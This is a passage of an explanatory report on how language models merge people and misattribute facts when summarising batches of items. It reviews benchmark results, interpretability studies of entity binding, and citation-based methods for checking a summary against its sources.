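Without examples, every model, including GPT-4, merged different people in about one answer in five. With examples, the number of merged answers fell by more than a third for GPT-4 but hardly changed for the other models. Chiang and Lee had found no benefit from giving examples with ambiguous names, but their example biographies covered only one person. A model may need an example that keeps several people apart.

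The merged rate probably overstates how many answers were false. A reader who sees three birthplaces may realise that there are three judges. The category also includes answers that name one person properly but give another person's fact without a name. Conversely, the automatic scoring would count an answer as complete if it gave all the full names but swapped facts between the people. Lee and colleagues checked 600 answers by hand and found no such swaps.

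The lack of swaps suggests that the models usually kept track of which fact belonged to whom when they wrote out the full names. The mergers appeared where the distinguishing names were missing. This is a concern for phone alerts because a summary of a few words often has no room for "Marta" and "Daniel".

Given a single passage, the models recovered 77–86% of the words in the correct answer on average, but with several passages and several correct answers, they recovered 39–63%. Much of that drop comes from omitted answers rather than merged ones, since GPT-3.5 in particular often gave only one answer.

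### Newer models

Later studies reused the AmbigDocs questions but didn't count mergers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 of the questions, each with all its passages in one prompt. Llama 3.3 70B gave every correct answer for 54.2% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini for 51.5% and Qwen2.5 72B for 41.2%. When separate copies of the model each read one passage and then compared answers, the scores rose to 58.2%, 63.0% and 52.7%. But the scores depend only on which answers appear, so a response that listed all three states as the birthplace of one Judge Day would count as correct.

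Wang and colleagues also varied how many documents supported each of two correct answers. When one answer had one document and the other had up to three, the single-prompt score fell by as much as 8%, which they attribute to the model favouring the better-documented answer. Given three alerts about Daniel Klein and one about Marta, a summary might leave out Marta's story, which would be an omission rather than a conflation error.

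The most recent results come from *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that studied errors late in summaries). The paper uses ContextConflict, a collection of 5,781 cases with conflicting texts, of which 1,000 are name collisions from AmbigDocs. In one case, the question is what Peter Cusack is known for. One passage is about a London musician who records wildlife, and the other is about an Australian rugby league player who worked part-time as a plumber. The models had to answer in two or three sentences, so the task is closer to writing a short summary than a full biography.

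Yang and colleagues measured *balance*, or how evenly an answer draws on the passages. They used a separate small model to estimate each passage's contribution from how much it raised the probability of the answer. A score of 0 means all passages contribute equally, and 100 means only one contributes. With two passages, the score is the difference between their percentage shares, so a score of 26 means a split of 63 to 37.

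| Model | Balance (lower is more even) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.5 | 92.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 24.3 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.1 | 81.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.9 | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.5 | 78.5% |

Faithfulness here is the share of atomic claims that the passages, taken together, support, and FActScore pools support in the same way. An answer that gave the musician's albums and the rugby player's grand finals to one Peter Cusack could therefore get a perfect score on both measures. These figures show that the models still rely unevenly on different passages and sometimes add unsupported claims, but not how often they merge people. There appears to be no published merge rate on these questions for GPT-5 or any later model.

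Earlier text also had more influence in all seven models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first passage accounted for 69% of the contributions in the name-collision cases, and still for 59% after Yang and colleagues shuffled the passages. This fits Xie and Alanwar's finding that order changes how a model judges an item, though it doesn't measure conflation.

Other recent work suggests that shared names remain a problem, though it tests whether AI agents choose the right person rather than whether they merge two people. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, gave agents 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when the user could have meant more than one Alex. Agents that went ahead without checking whom the user meant chose the right tool every time but the wrong person, document or account in 24–26% of runs. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and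 in some of them any choice counted as wrong because the agent should have asked, so the rate for ordinary requests would be lower.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) gives a reason such errors are hard to notice. Search agents running on models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro detected false statements in a question more easily than ambiguous names. A false statement tends to contradict the search results, but a page about a different person with the same name may not.

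### From full names to nothing in common

In a batch of unrelated items, two people may not share a name at all. Roughly,

merged people per batch = (pairs of people who share a name) × (chance that the model merges a pair).

The experiments measure only the second factor. The first depends on batch size. Suppose one pair of people in 1,000 shares a surname. If five alerts are each about a different person, they contain ten pairs of people, and the chance of at least one shared surname is about 1%. With fifty such alerts there are 1,225 pairs, and the chance is about 71%. The surname rate is invented, but the example shows why shared names matter more in a weekly digest than in a short stack of alerts.

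#### Surnames and family words

The Grundy and Day cases show that a shared surname can be enough to cause a merger. In both cases, the question used the ambiguous name. A summariser can create the same ambiguity by shortening "Marta Klein" to "Klein". Lee and colleagues don't report separate rates for shared surnames and shared full names, so it isn't clear how much less often a surname alone leads to a merger.

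*StaleBench* (2026), a test of the memory of AI agents, includes 1,122 short forms of names. Only 3.5% of them fit more than one subject, but these affect 17% of the subjects. In private messages, words such as "mom" can also refer to more than one person. *Time and Space* (2026), a design for the memory of personal assistants, gives the example of a family in which "mom" means both someone's mother and their mother-in-law. It warns that once software has stored a link to the wrong person, nothing distinguishes that link from a correct one.

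Sometimes the input doesn't contain enough information to tell people apart. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested models on records of people from the Mongol Empire's era, including five pairs of records with identical names that referred to different people. Given only the names, all five models failed on all five pairs, which they could have got right only by guessing. A model given only the alert "Klein resigns" would similarly lack the information to tell which Klein had resigned.

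More context can make it easier to decide whether two items with the same name are the same thing, especially if the software makes that decision in a separate step. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) is a large database of facts extracted from a language model. When its software judged that an item was the same thing as an existing entry with the same label, it was right 98% of the time. It was also right in all 100 sampled pairs that shared a label but that it had kept apart. The 98% is less impressive if most items with the same label are the same thing, but that would not easily explain the 100 correct separations.

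#### Places and topics

AmbigDocs also covers things other than people, such as a Lake Whitney in Connecticut that supplies water and another in Texas that controls floods. These are different places with the same name, whereas a story about Osten's mayor and one about its hospital are set in the same town, which a summary can correctly mention once for both. The name tests don't show whether a shared setting makes a model more likely to move facts between stories.

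These tests also don't separate the effect of a shared name from that of a shared topic. To build each question, Lee and colleagues looked for two passages that shared a name and a run of four to nine words, so that one question would fit both. Two judges with the same surname are therefore a harder test than a mayor and a football coach. The task also encouraged models to merge different people, because a question about "Judge Day" or a request for a biography of "the person" implies that there is only one person, which a prompt to summarise five alerts does not.

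#### Items that share nothing

These tests provide almost no evidence about items with no name, place or topic in common. Nothing would lead a model to mistake a chemical fire for a hospital ward, so a summary such as "Fire injures 30" must come from some other failure. D-FActScore would still catch that error if it checked the summary of the fire only against the fire's own alert.

False links between separate events are harder to catch. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true and the sentence doesn't confuse the city with the mountain, but the mountain's height doesn't explain the city's population. They left such errors to future work, so even a perfect D-FActScore wouldn't rule out a false link such as "Varga recalls baby food after fire".

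## How models keep track of which fact belongs to whom

When a summary contains "Fire injures 30" but the 30 belongs to another item, the model's binding may have failed. Binding is the model's internal link between the fire and the fire's own number. Researchers can study such links in open models, where anyone can read and overwrite the internal states, which are the long lists of numbers a model computes at each token.

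The prompts in these studies are simple. One is "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", followed by a question about who loves pie. Both names are in the prompt, so to answer "Ann" the model needs some record that Ann goes with pie. That record can't come from training, because "Ann" doesn't refer to any particular person here, so the model has to form it while processing the prompt.

### Tags for names and facts

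Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, argued that models track which fact belongs to whom with abstract tags called *binding IDs*. In one of their prompts, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model's state at "Alice" combines the name with a tag for the first pair, and its state at "France" combines the country with a matching tag. When asked which city Bob lives in, the model finds the country whose tag matches Bob's and answers "Bangkok".

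They proposed that the two parts simply add up. For a fact *a* in pair number *k*,

state(*a*, *k*) = *f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*),

where *f*(*a*) represents the country and *b*(*k*) is the tag. If so, one can subtract one tag and add the other without changing the country. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many prompts. They then exchanged the tags inside a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, leaving the text as it was.

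| Change inside the model | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors instead | 97–98% | 100% |

When the researchers exchanged only the countries' tags, Alice's tag matched Thailand's, and the model almost never gave the right city. When they exchanged the people's tags as well, the tags matched correctly again and the model gave the right answers. This is strong evidence because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the effect they had predicted. The first exchange also produced something very like a conflation error, since both people and both countries were intact and only the links between them were wrong.

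Later work suggests that the tags are more like points on a scale than separate labels. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama 2 a list of seven boxes and their contents, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They found a direction in the model's internal states that tracks the order of the boxes. When they moved the state for Box Z one step along it, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone. After two steps it answered the map, and after three it gave the map again. After four it skipped the coat and answered the string, so the steps don't line up exactly with the items. Items next to each other in the prompt are also next to each other on this scale, and a small shift is enough to select the wrong one.

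In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), the same three researchers, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, extended this to several facts about each person. They report that the model arranges its facts roughly in a grid, with one direction for the person and another for the kind of fact, such as where someone was born or lives now. Kinds of fact with similar meanings are close together, so "works as" is near "serves as" but further from "hates being". In Osten, "resigns over" and "gets a ban for" might also be close, since both introduce the reason for somebody's disgrace. But the grid comes from machine-written texts with a controlled structure, and nobody has looked for it in news alerts.

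Models learn to bind from their training text. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch and found that binding IDs emerged when the training data were varied enough, whatever the design of the network. In a related task about patterns of tokens, they made data in which each token always played the same role. Networks with a small vocabulary answered correctly by memorising which token goes where, but failed when the roles were reversed. A large model has seen far more varied text, but some facts are still predictable from association alone. For example, hospitals often report injuries, so a model may easily write "Osten hospital reports 12 injured in plant fire" without checking who reported what.

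### Three routes to an answer

The first studies of binding used two or three pairs, and position explained the results well. To find out what Ann loves, the model would note that Ann is in the second pair and fetch the food from the second pair. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether this still works with up to 20 groups, and found that models use three routes:

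- The *positional* route goes by the place of the group in the list, as in "the second pair".
- The *lexical* route goes by the word in the question, as in "the pair with Ann in it".
- The *reflexive* route uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer word.

The third route exists because these models read from left to right. In "Ann loves pie", the model computes its state at "Ann" before it reaches "pie", so that state can't contain anything about pie, and a search for a name marked with "pie" would find nothing. Instead, the state at "pie" stores a pointer back to "Ann". When the question is "Who loves pie?", the model uses the word "pie" to retrieve that pointer.

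All three routes normally lead to the same answer, so the right answer doesn't show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with two prompts. The first says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. They ran the model on the second prompt, copied its internal state at the last token just before it fetched the answer, and pasted this state into a run on the first prompt. Each route then predicts a different answer:

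| Route | What the copied state carries | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the pair with Ann in it | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| No effect | nothing the model uses | tea |

They also checked that the reflexive route carries a pointer rather than the answer itself, by changing the answer in the second prompt to "cod", a word missing from the first. When they copied the state at the usual layer, the model did not answer "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to. The model did answer "cod" when they copied the state one layer later, by which point it had fetched the word.

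#### Why position blurs in the middle

The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With 20 groups in the prompt, position alone determined the answer when the copied state indicated a group at the start or end of the list. When it indicated a group in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers. The lexical and reflexive routes explained many of the others, and most of the rest were facts from groups close to the indicated position.

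Gur-Arieh and colleagues traced this to how the models store position. They trained a simple classifier to predict which group an internal state belonged to. The first and last groups were easy to identify, but the states for the middle groups overlapped, and the overlap increased as the list grew from 5 to 20 groups. The study doesn't establish why models store the middle of a list less distinctly.

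They summed up the three routes in a formula for the score of each group *i*:

score(*i*) = *w*ₚ · *N*(*i*; *p*, *σ*²) + *w*ₗ · **1**[*i* = *l*] + *w*ᵣ · **1**[*i* = *r*],

where *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive routes point to. The weights *w* set how strong each route is, and **1**[…] is again 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. *N* is a bell curve around position *p*, and its width *σ* is greatest for groups in the middle. The lexical and reflexive routes therefore add to the score of exactly one group, while the positional route also raises the scores of its neighbours. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions matched one model's answers at 0.95. A version with only a sharp position signal managed 0.44, which is worse than treating every group as equally likely (0.50).

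#### How the neighbour's fact could get in

Suppose a model is writing about the chemical fire, the third of the five Osten alerts, and uses position alone to choose which alert to take the next fact from. If the chance of choosing each alert follows a bell curve centred on the third, with a standard deviation of one position, the model takes the fact from the right alert 40% of the time, from each neighbouring alert 24%, and from the first and the last 5% each. The standard deviation is invented, but the example shows why imprecise tracking of position would usually lead the model to take a wrong fact from a nearby alert.

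The fact also has to fit the sentence. "Fire injures" should be followed by a number of people, and the baby food recall next to the fire contains no number. The only numbers in the batch are the 12 injured and the 30 beds, so with the same bell curve the model would write "30" about one time in eight.

Real models should do much better than this, because the lexical and reflexive routes correct the position. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made two routes point to the same group, the model consistently gave that group's answer. A blurred position risks an error only if the other routes are weak or have nothing to match. In one test, the researchers removed the words that the lexical and reflexive routes pointed to, and the model's answers scattered around the position.

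A shared name might have a similar effect. "Klein" fits both the mayor's alert and the coach's, so the name alone doesn't identify which one to use, and the two alerts are next to each other. This would fit the mergers of people with the same name, but *Mixing Mechanisms* didn't test it, because all the names within each prompt were different.

Longer items may be riskier than short ones. When the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in all, the lexical route weakened and the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. A weekly digest of long abstracts is closer to this condition than five phone alerts are. If position causes conflation in summaries, errors should join neighbouring items more often than distant ones, and reordering a batch should change which facts get mixed up. Xie and Alanwar found effects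 of order and slot in batched verdicts, which are compatible with this, but verdicts contain no facts that could move between items.

### Right inside, wrong in the answer

A model may also have the right link and still give the wrong answer. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tested how often this happens in 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt listed eight nouns randomly paired with eight action words, then 64 random tokens as a distraction, and ended with a question about which action word went with one of the nouns.

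For each model, the researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the correct word from the model's internal state. They used a third of the prompts to train it, a third to choose the best layer, and a third to test it. Fourteen of the models made enough mistakes to study. For the median model, the probe found the correct word in 29% of the cases where the model's own answer was wrong, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among the eight words in the prompt. If some of those hits were lucky guesses, the right answer was readable by this method in perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the failures.

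The probe might have been detecting which words were in the prompt, or which came last. To rule this out, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list the same and changed only the noun in the question. In 15 of the 16 models, the probe's answers followed the question more often than expected by chance.

They then tried to repair the errors in eight of the models, this time with six pairs and a longer distraction. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they pushed the model's internal state away from the word it was about to give and towards the word the probe had read. This technique, known as steering, didn't use the correct answer. It raised accuracy by 0.168 on average, or about 17 percentage points, but the gains were very uneven:

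| Model | Accuracy with eight pairs | Six pairs, before steering | Six pairs, after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 25.9% | 32.3% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.7% | 32.0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 68.7% | 48.7% | 76.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 94.3% | 88.7% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.9% | 89.0% | 89.7% |

Pushing towards the probe's word corrected between 10% and 67% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, while a random push of the same size corrected between 2% and 18%, so the direction of the push mattered. But pushing towards the probe's word also made some correct answers wrong, as many as 36% of them in Qwen2.5-1.5B, because the probe is sometimes wrong when the model is right.

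The steering test comes closer to measuring conflation than the first test does. It scored only the six words in the prompt as possible answers, so every wrong answer was a word that belonged to another noun. Before steering, Qwen2.5-14B gave another noun's word in 11% of cases, though it could not leave the answer blank and had to answer after 256 tokens of distracting text.

The first column shows how quickly the problem shrinks in better models. Qwen2.5-14B, from 2024, was already right 97.9% of the time with eight pairs, and much stronger models exist now. Instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, matters as well as size. It raised OLMo-2-7B's score from 68.7% to 94.3%, so it's hard to say how well the model on an iPhone would do. Qwen2.5-3B is about the same size and scored only 35.6%, but the version tested had no instruction training, and Apple's model is built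 to follow instructions.

Small error rates can add up in a summary because it contains several facts. If a model retrieved each fact correctly 97.9% of the time and its mistakes were independent, a summary with ten facts would contain at least one mistake about 19% of the time. The real figure for five short alerts is probably lower, because a stack of alerts has no block of random tokens in the middle.

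### Similar entries that pile up

Another line of research overloads the model with similar entries. Psychologists call it *proactive interference* when something a person learned earlier makes it harder to recall something newer. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) adapted a memory test from psychology for language models. The prompt is a stream of entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and "landform: valley", with 46 categories whose values keep changing. At the end, the model has to give the latest value for each category.

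Recall fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of earlier values, so going from 10 values to 20 lowered recall about as much as going from 100 to 200. The wrong answers were mostly older values from the same category, at least until there were so many earlier values that models also began to invent answers.

Longer prompts alone don't explain the decline. In another test, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two, but less than 5% of its answers were right when it had to report all 46. A digest also has to report on many items at once, so this result may be more relevant to summaries than the effect of accumulated old values.

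In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) repeated the test with 39 models. Average accuracy for the latest value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. Accuracy for the first value fell less, to 25%. Newer models differed widely. On a score that combines accuracy at every number of values tested, with a maximum of about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170 for the latest values and GPT-5 scored 99.

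They also sorted 9,753 errors on the latest values, including some from models that hadn't completed the full test. In 56.1% of the errors, the model gave another value from the same category, and in 42.5% it gave no value. Only 0.7% were values from a different category, which is an important limit on applying these results to unrelated items.

But the categories were easy to tell apart. A model that needs a landform can rule out "harpsichord" without tracking which entry it came from, whereas the number 30 could count either beds or injured people. The 0.7% is therefore good evidence that models keep facts of different kinds separate, but weak evidence that they do the same with two numbers or two reasons for losing a job.

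Ordinary interference should also occur in real stacks of alerts. If one alert gives the number of people injured in a fire as 12 and a later one gives it as 15, a summary may use the old figure, which is outdated but belongs to the right fire.

### Finding, shortening and storytelling

In all of these tests, the question specifies which facts to find, whether one or 46. A summariser has no such question, so it has to choose what to mention, decide which facts can share a sentence, and keep the result short. Conflation could therefore come from failing to retrieve the right fact, but it could also come from compression or a tendency to form a coherent story.

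Failed retrieval has the most detailed evidence, including experiments in which changing the internal links changed the answers as predicted. None of those experiments had a model write a summary, so they show only that conflation could happen this way. Retrieval failure seems unlikely to be the main cause when a strong current model summarises five short alerts. It is more plausible in small models, in long digests, and when two items share a name.

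#### Too few words

Compression can produce a false claim even if the model retrieves everything correctly. Suppose a model could answer any question about the two Kleins but has to summarise their stories in six words or fewer. It might write "Osten mayor and coach out over betting", which is one word too long, and then drop "and coach". The first version was already wrong because it gave the same reason for both people, and the cut leaves a false claim about the mayor alone.

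The evidence for this cause comes from actual summaries, but much of it is old. In *FEQA* (2020), factual errors were more common in summary sentences that copied less and condensed more of the source. The fused sentences that Lebanoff and colleagues studied fit this pattern, since the more complex ways of joining sentences produced incorrect facts in up to 75% of cases. Both findings are correlations, and sentences that condense more may also cover harder material.

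In an even older example, shortening a single sentence gave a verb the wrong subject. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) describes a system that shortened a sentence about the postponed repatriation of Bosnian Muslims to "bosnian moslems postponed". The paper suggests this happened because those words were closer to "postponed" in the source than "repatriation" was. Newer models write far better, but in *HALoGEN* (2025), wrong entities and wrong predicates (what a sentence says about its subject) were still common among the errors in the better models' summaries.

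A more recent study, *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026), had models summarise the same passage at increasing lengths and measured how many questions another model could answer from each summary. Below about 300 words, small models such as GPT-5-nano did about as well as larger ones, so a better model may not help much when space is short. But the measure doesn't distinguish missing facts from false ones, and 300 words is much longer than a phone alert. The study shows how much detail is lost as summaries get shorter, but nothing yet shows how many more facts are wrongly combined.

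#### A better story

A model can write "Varga recalls baby food after fire" without misplacing any fact. Lack of space doesn't explain the "after" either, because "Plant fire; baby food recall" is shorter. The model may add it because a story is better when one event leads to the other.

Models sometimes supply causes that the data don't support. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024), three models wrote press release headlines about meaningless correlations. Some headlines stated a cause, and this was more likely when the prompt contained a mistaken belief. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro or GPT-4o mini. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025), three models judged health scenarios whose data gave no grounds for a causal link, and all three regularly inferred one. Both tasks, however, put two things side by side and invited the model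 to relate them, whereas a model summarising alerts about a fire and a recall isn't asked how they are connected.

There is less support for the idea that a general tendency to tell stories makes models unfaithful. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B that are more active in more story-like text. Switching these features off in Llama made its output less story-like. Human judges compared this output with text produced with random features switched off, and in 78 of 90 pairs they picked the latter as more story-like.

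If these features also caused false claims, switching them off should make the models more faithful. On a test of common misconceptions, switching them off raised both models' scores by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points compared with switching off random features. On a test closer to summarising, where the model should prefer a reply that agrees with a given text, Gemma's score fell by 2.0 points and Llama's hardly changed. A third test showed no clear effect. The models only rated fixed answers, so the features might still matter when a model writes freely.

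#### Telling the causes apart

An experimenter could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time and generating each summary many times:

| Suspected cause | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed retrieval | Keep the batch and ask directly how many people the fire injured | The model answers "30" here too |
| Blurred position | Move the hospital alert further from the fire | "30" appears less often |
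| Compression | Allow 50 words in place of ten | The false join disappears |
| Pull towards a story | Replace the fire with an alert of the same length that couldn't explain a recall | The word "after" disappears |

The direct question names the fire, which helps the lexical route. A model might therefore answer "12" and still retrieve the wrong number when it writes the summary with no question to guide it. With an open model, researchers could also train a probe to read the injury count from the internal state just before the model writes "30". If the probe's output was "12", the model would have had the right number available and failed to use it.

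## Checking a summary's claims against its sources

Most people who use a summariser can't inspect the model's internal states, but they can use a program to check the summary against the items it came from. The standard measures for this come from research on citations, where a model has to name its sources for every sentence it writes.

### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark in which a model answers questions from a set of 100-word passages and cites up to three of them for each sentence. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences fully supported by their cited passages. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that contribute to this support.

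Both measures rely on an entailment check. Let φ(*P*, *s*) be 1 if the checking model decides that the text *P* entails the sentence *s*, and 0 if it doesn't. A sentence *s* that cites the passages *C* has a recall of 1 if

φ(*C* joined into one text, *s*) = 1,

and otherwise 0. A citation *c* is irrelevant if

φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1,

which means that *c* can't support the sentence alone and the other passages don't need its help. A citation has a precision of 1 if it is not irrelevant and its sentence has a recall of 1.

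Suppose the Osten digest contains the line "The mayor quit over a housing vote and the coach got a betting ban", citing alerts A and B. The two alerts together support the whole line, but neither does alone, so recall is 1 and both citations are precise. If the model had also cited the fire alert, that citation would be irrelevant and precision would drop to two out of three.

Suppose the summary contains the line "Mayor Klein resigned and got a ban for betting", again citing A and B. A perfect entailment check would reject it, because in the joined text Daniel Klein got the ban. But if the check wrongly accepts it, both citations again count as precise, since each alert supplies a part that the other lacks. The composite claim then scores the same on these measures as a legitimate combination.

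The check in ALCE matched human judgements 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision, but it can't recognise partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a case in which one cited passage supports a whole sentence and another supports half of it. ALCE counts the second passage as redundant, although it is a reasonable citation. *ALiiCE* therefore checks the citations of each atomic claim separately.

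Models often cite passages that don't support what they write. When Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT and GPT-4 answer questions from a Reddit forum for plain explanations, the cited passages fully supported only about half of the sentences. For ambiguous factual questions, the figure was about 70%. Those models date from 2023, and wrong citations may now be a smaller part of the problem. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts confirmed 59 distinct errors in a system's answers. Six were fabricated attributions and 25 were wrong numerical thresholds.

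An app could also use the check to choose among several drafts of a digest. Gao and colleagues tried this by generating four answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest automatic recall. On the ambiguous questions, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points, but the score from human judges rose by only 4.6. Choosing the draft that passes the check partly selects for mistakes the check doesn't detect.

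### One item for each subject

Pooled support and single-item support differ only in the order of two words. For a group of facts about one subject,

- pooled support means that for *every* fact there is *some* item that supports it;
- single-item support means that there is *some* item that supports *every* fact.

Writing out which alert supports each part of "Mayor Klein resigned and got a ban for betting" makes the difference easy to see.

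| Fact | Item A | Item B | Items C, D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein is the mayor | yes | no | no |
| Klein resigned | yes | no | no |
| Klein got a ban for betting | no | yes | no |

The claim has pooled support because every row contains a "yes", but it lacks single-item support because no column has a "yes" in all three rows. The legitimate line about the mayor and the coach has two subjects, so each subject gets its own table, and in each table one alert supports every row.

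The stricter condition is useful because real checkers miss errors like attributing one Klein's ban to the other, and because splitting a sentence into facts can remove the information about which Klein it refers to. A perfect checker wouldn't need the condition, because it could compare the whole sentence with all five alerts and notice the error.

### A procedure from published parts

One can turn the condition into a procedure for checking a digest:

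1. Split each sentence into atomic facts, and note any words that connect them, such as "after", "because" or "reports".
2. Group the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person, thing or event.
3. For each group, look for one item that supports all of its facts.
4. If the sentence states a link between two groups, look for an item that states the link.
5. Flag every sentence that fails step 3 or step 4.

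This procedure combines published methods, but there appears to be no published test of it as a whole on grouped summaries. The splitting comes from FActScore. The grouping, and the rule that one source must support each group, come from Chiang and Lee's D-FActScore. They used GPT-3.5 for the grouping, and the average number of people it found in a paragraph was within 0.1 of the average that human annotators found. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) contains a prompt similar to step 3, which tells a judging model to look first for a single document that supports a claim and to consider combinations only if it finds none.

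Step 4 has the least research behind it, because D-FActScore doesn't cover false links. *CoVer* (2026), a fact-checking method, at least allows for different verdicts on different parts of a claim, as when an attribution is correct but the causal link is false.

Applied to Osten, the procedure gives these results:

| Summary line | Item that supports each group | Stated link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
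| "Mayor quits over housing vote; betting ban for coach" | mayor: A; coach: B | none | passes |
| "Mayor Klein resigned and got a ban for betting" | Mayor Klein: no item | none | flagged |
| "Fire injures 30" | fire: no item | none | flagged |
| "Varga recalls baby food after fire" | recall: D; fire: C | "after": no item | flagged |
| "Osten hospital reports 12 injured in plant fire" | fire: C; hospital: E | "reports": no item | flagged |

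The program must group the claims using only the summary. If it reads the alerts first, it may put the ban in its own group because the alerts show that Osten has two Kleins, and it will then find that item B supports the ban. But a reader of the digest doesn't know about the second Klein. Chiang and Lee told their annotators to ignore everything they knew about the names for the same reason.

Step 3 also gets riskier as the batch grows, because every additional item is another chance for the checker to accept something by mistake. If it wrongly accepts a group against any one item with probability *q*, then for *n* items

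chance of at least one wrong acceptance = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With an illustrative *q* of 2%, this is about 10% for five alerts and 64% for fifty abstracts. Most unrelated items should be easier to reject than a 2% rate implies, but checkers sometimes give a verdict even when they have no relevant text. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on real-world claims paired only with passages written for other claims. The systems still reached a verdict on 7–14% of the claims, when they should have answered that there wasn't enough information. In some of those cases the model may have learned the answer in training. A sensible precaution is to compare each group only with items that mention its subject.

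This would also save money. Checking each of fifty groups against each of fifty abstracts takes 2,500 comparisons. At the prices in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026), these would cost about $22 with GPT-6 Astra and about 12 cents with Jev, a "decision model" that returns a fixed answer and a probability but no text.

### Sound sentences that fail

The procedure will also flag some faithful sentences, such as "A fire that began in a storage hall injured 12" when the two details come from separate alerts about the same fire.

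The program could first merge alerts about the same event into one item, perhaps using a two-way entailment check like the one in Guan's system. But if it mistakenly merges the alerts about the two Kleins, it will then accept everything the digest wrongly claims about them. It may be better to keep the alerts separate and label such sentences "supported only by a combination", so that a person can look at both alerts.

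Heavy rewording causes false alarms too. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five automatic checkers on 11 datasets and found them biased against text that heavily paraphrases its source. Digests of alerts have to paraphrase because space is so limited. The most comparable figure comes from Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*. Their company's commercial checker wrongly rejected 35% of the one-sentence news summaries that their sources supported.

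Simple rules can make this worse. GauntletScore has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. Over the whole test, the rule caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones, even though it seems suited to catching errors like "Fire injures 30".

### How well current checkers do

The usual test for these checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each with a source text and a human label. The score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of two rates:

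balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught) ÷ 2.

Guessing whether a source supports a claim scores 50%. MiniCheck, a seven-billion-parameter model trained to check claims against sources, scores 77.4%, according to *ThinknCheck* (2026). The model introduced in that paper scores 78.1% with only one billion parameters. In November 2026, the best published score on the leaderboard was 79.5%, and GauntletScore matched it. Hobbs and Hinson estimate that their score could be off by about one point either way, so the order of the top scores means little.

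A good score on this test also doesn't guarantee a good score on others. *ThinknCheck* reports that MiniCheck scores exactly 50% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims.

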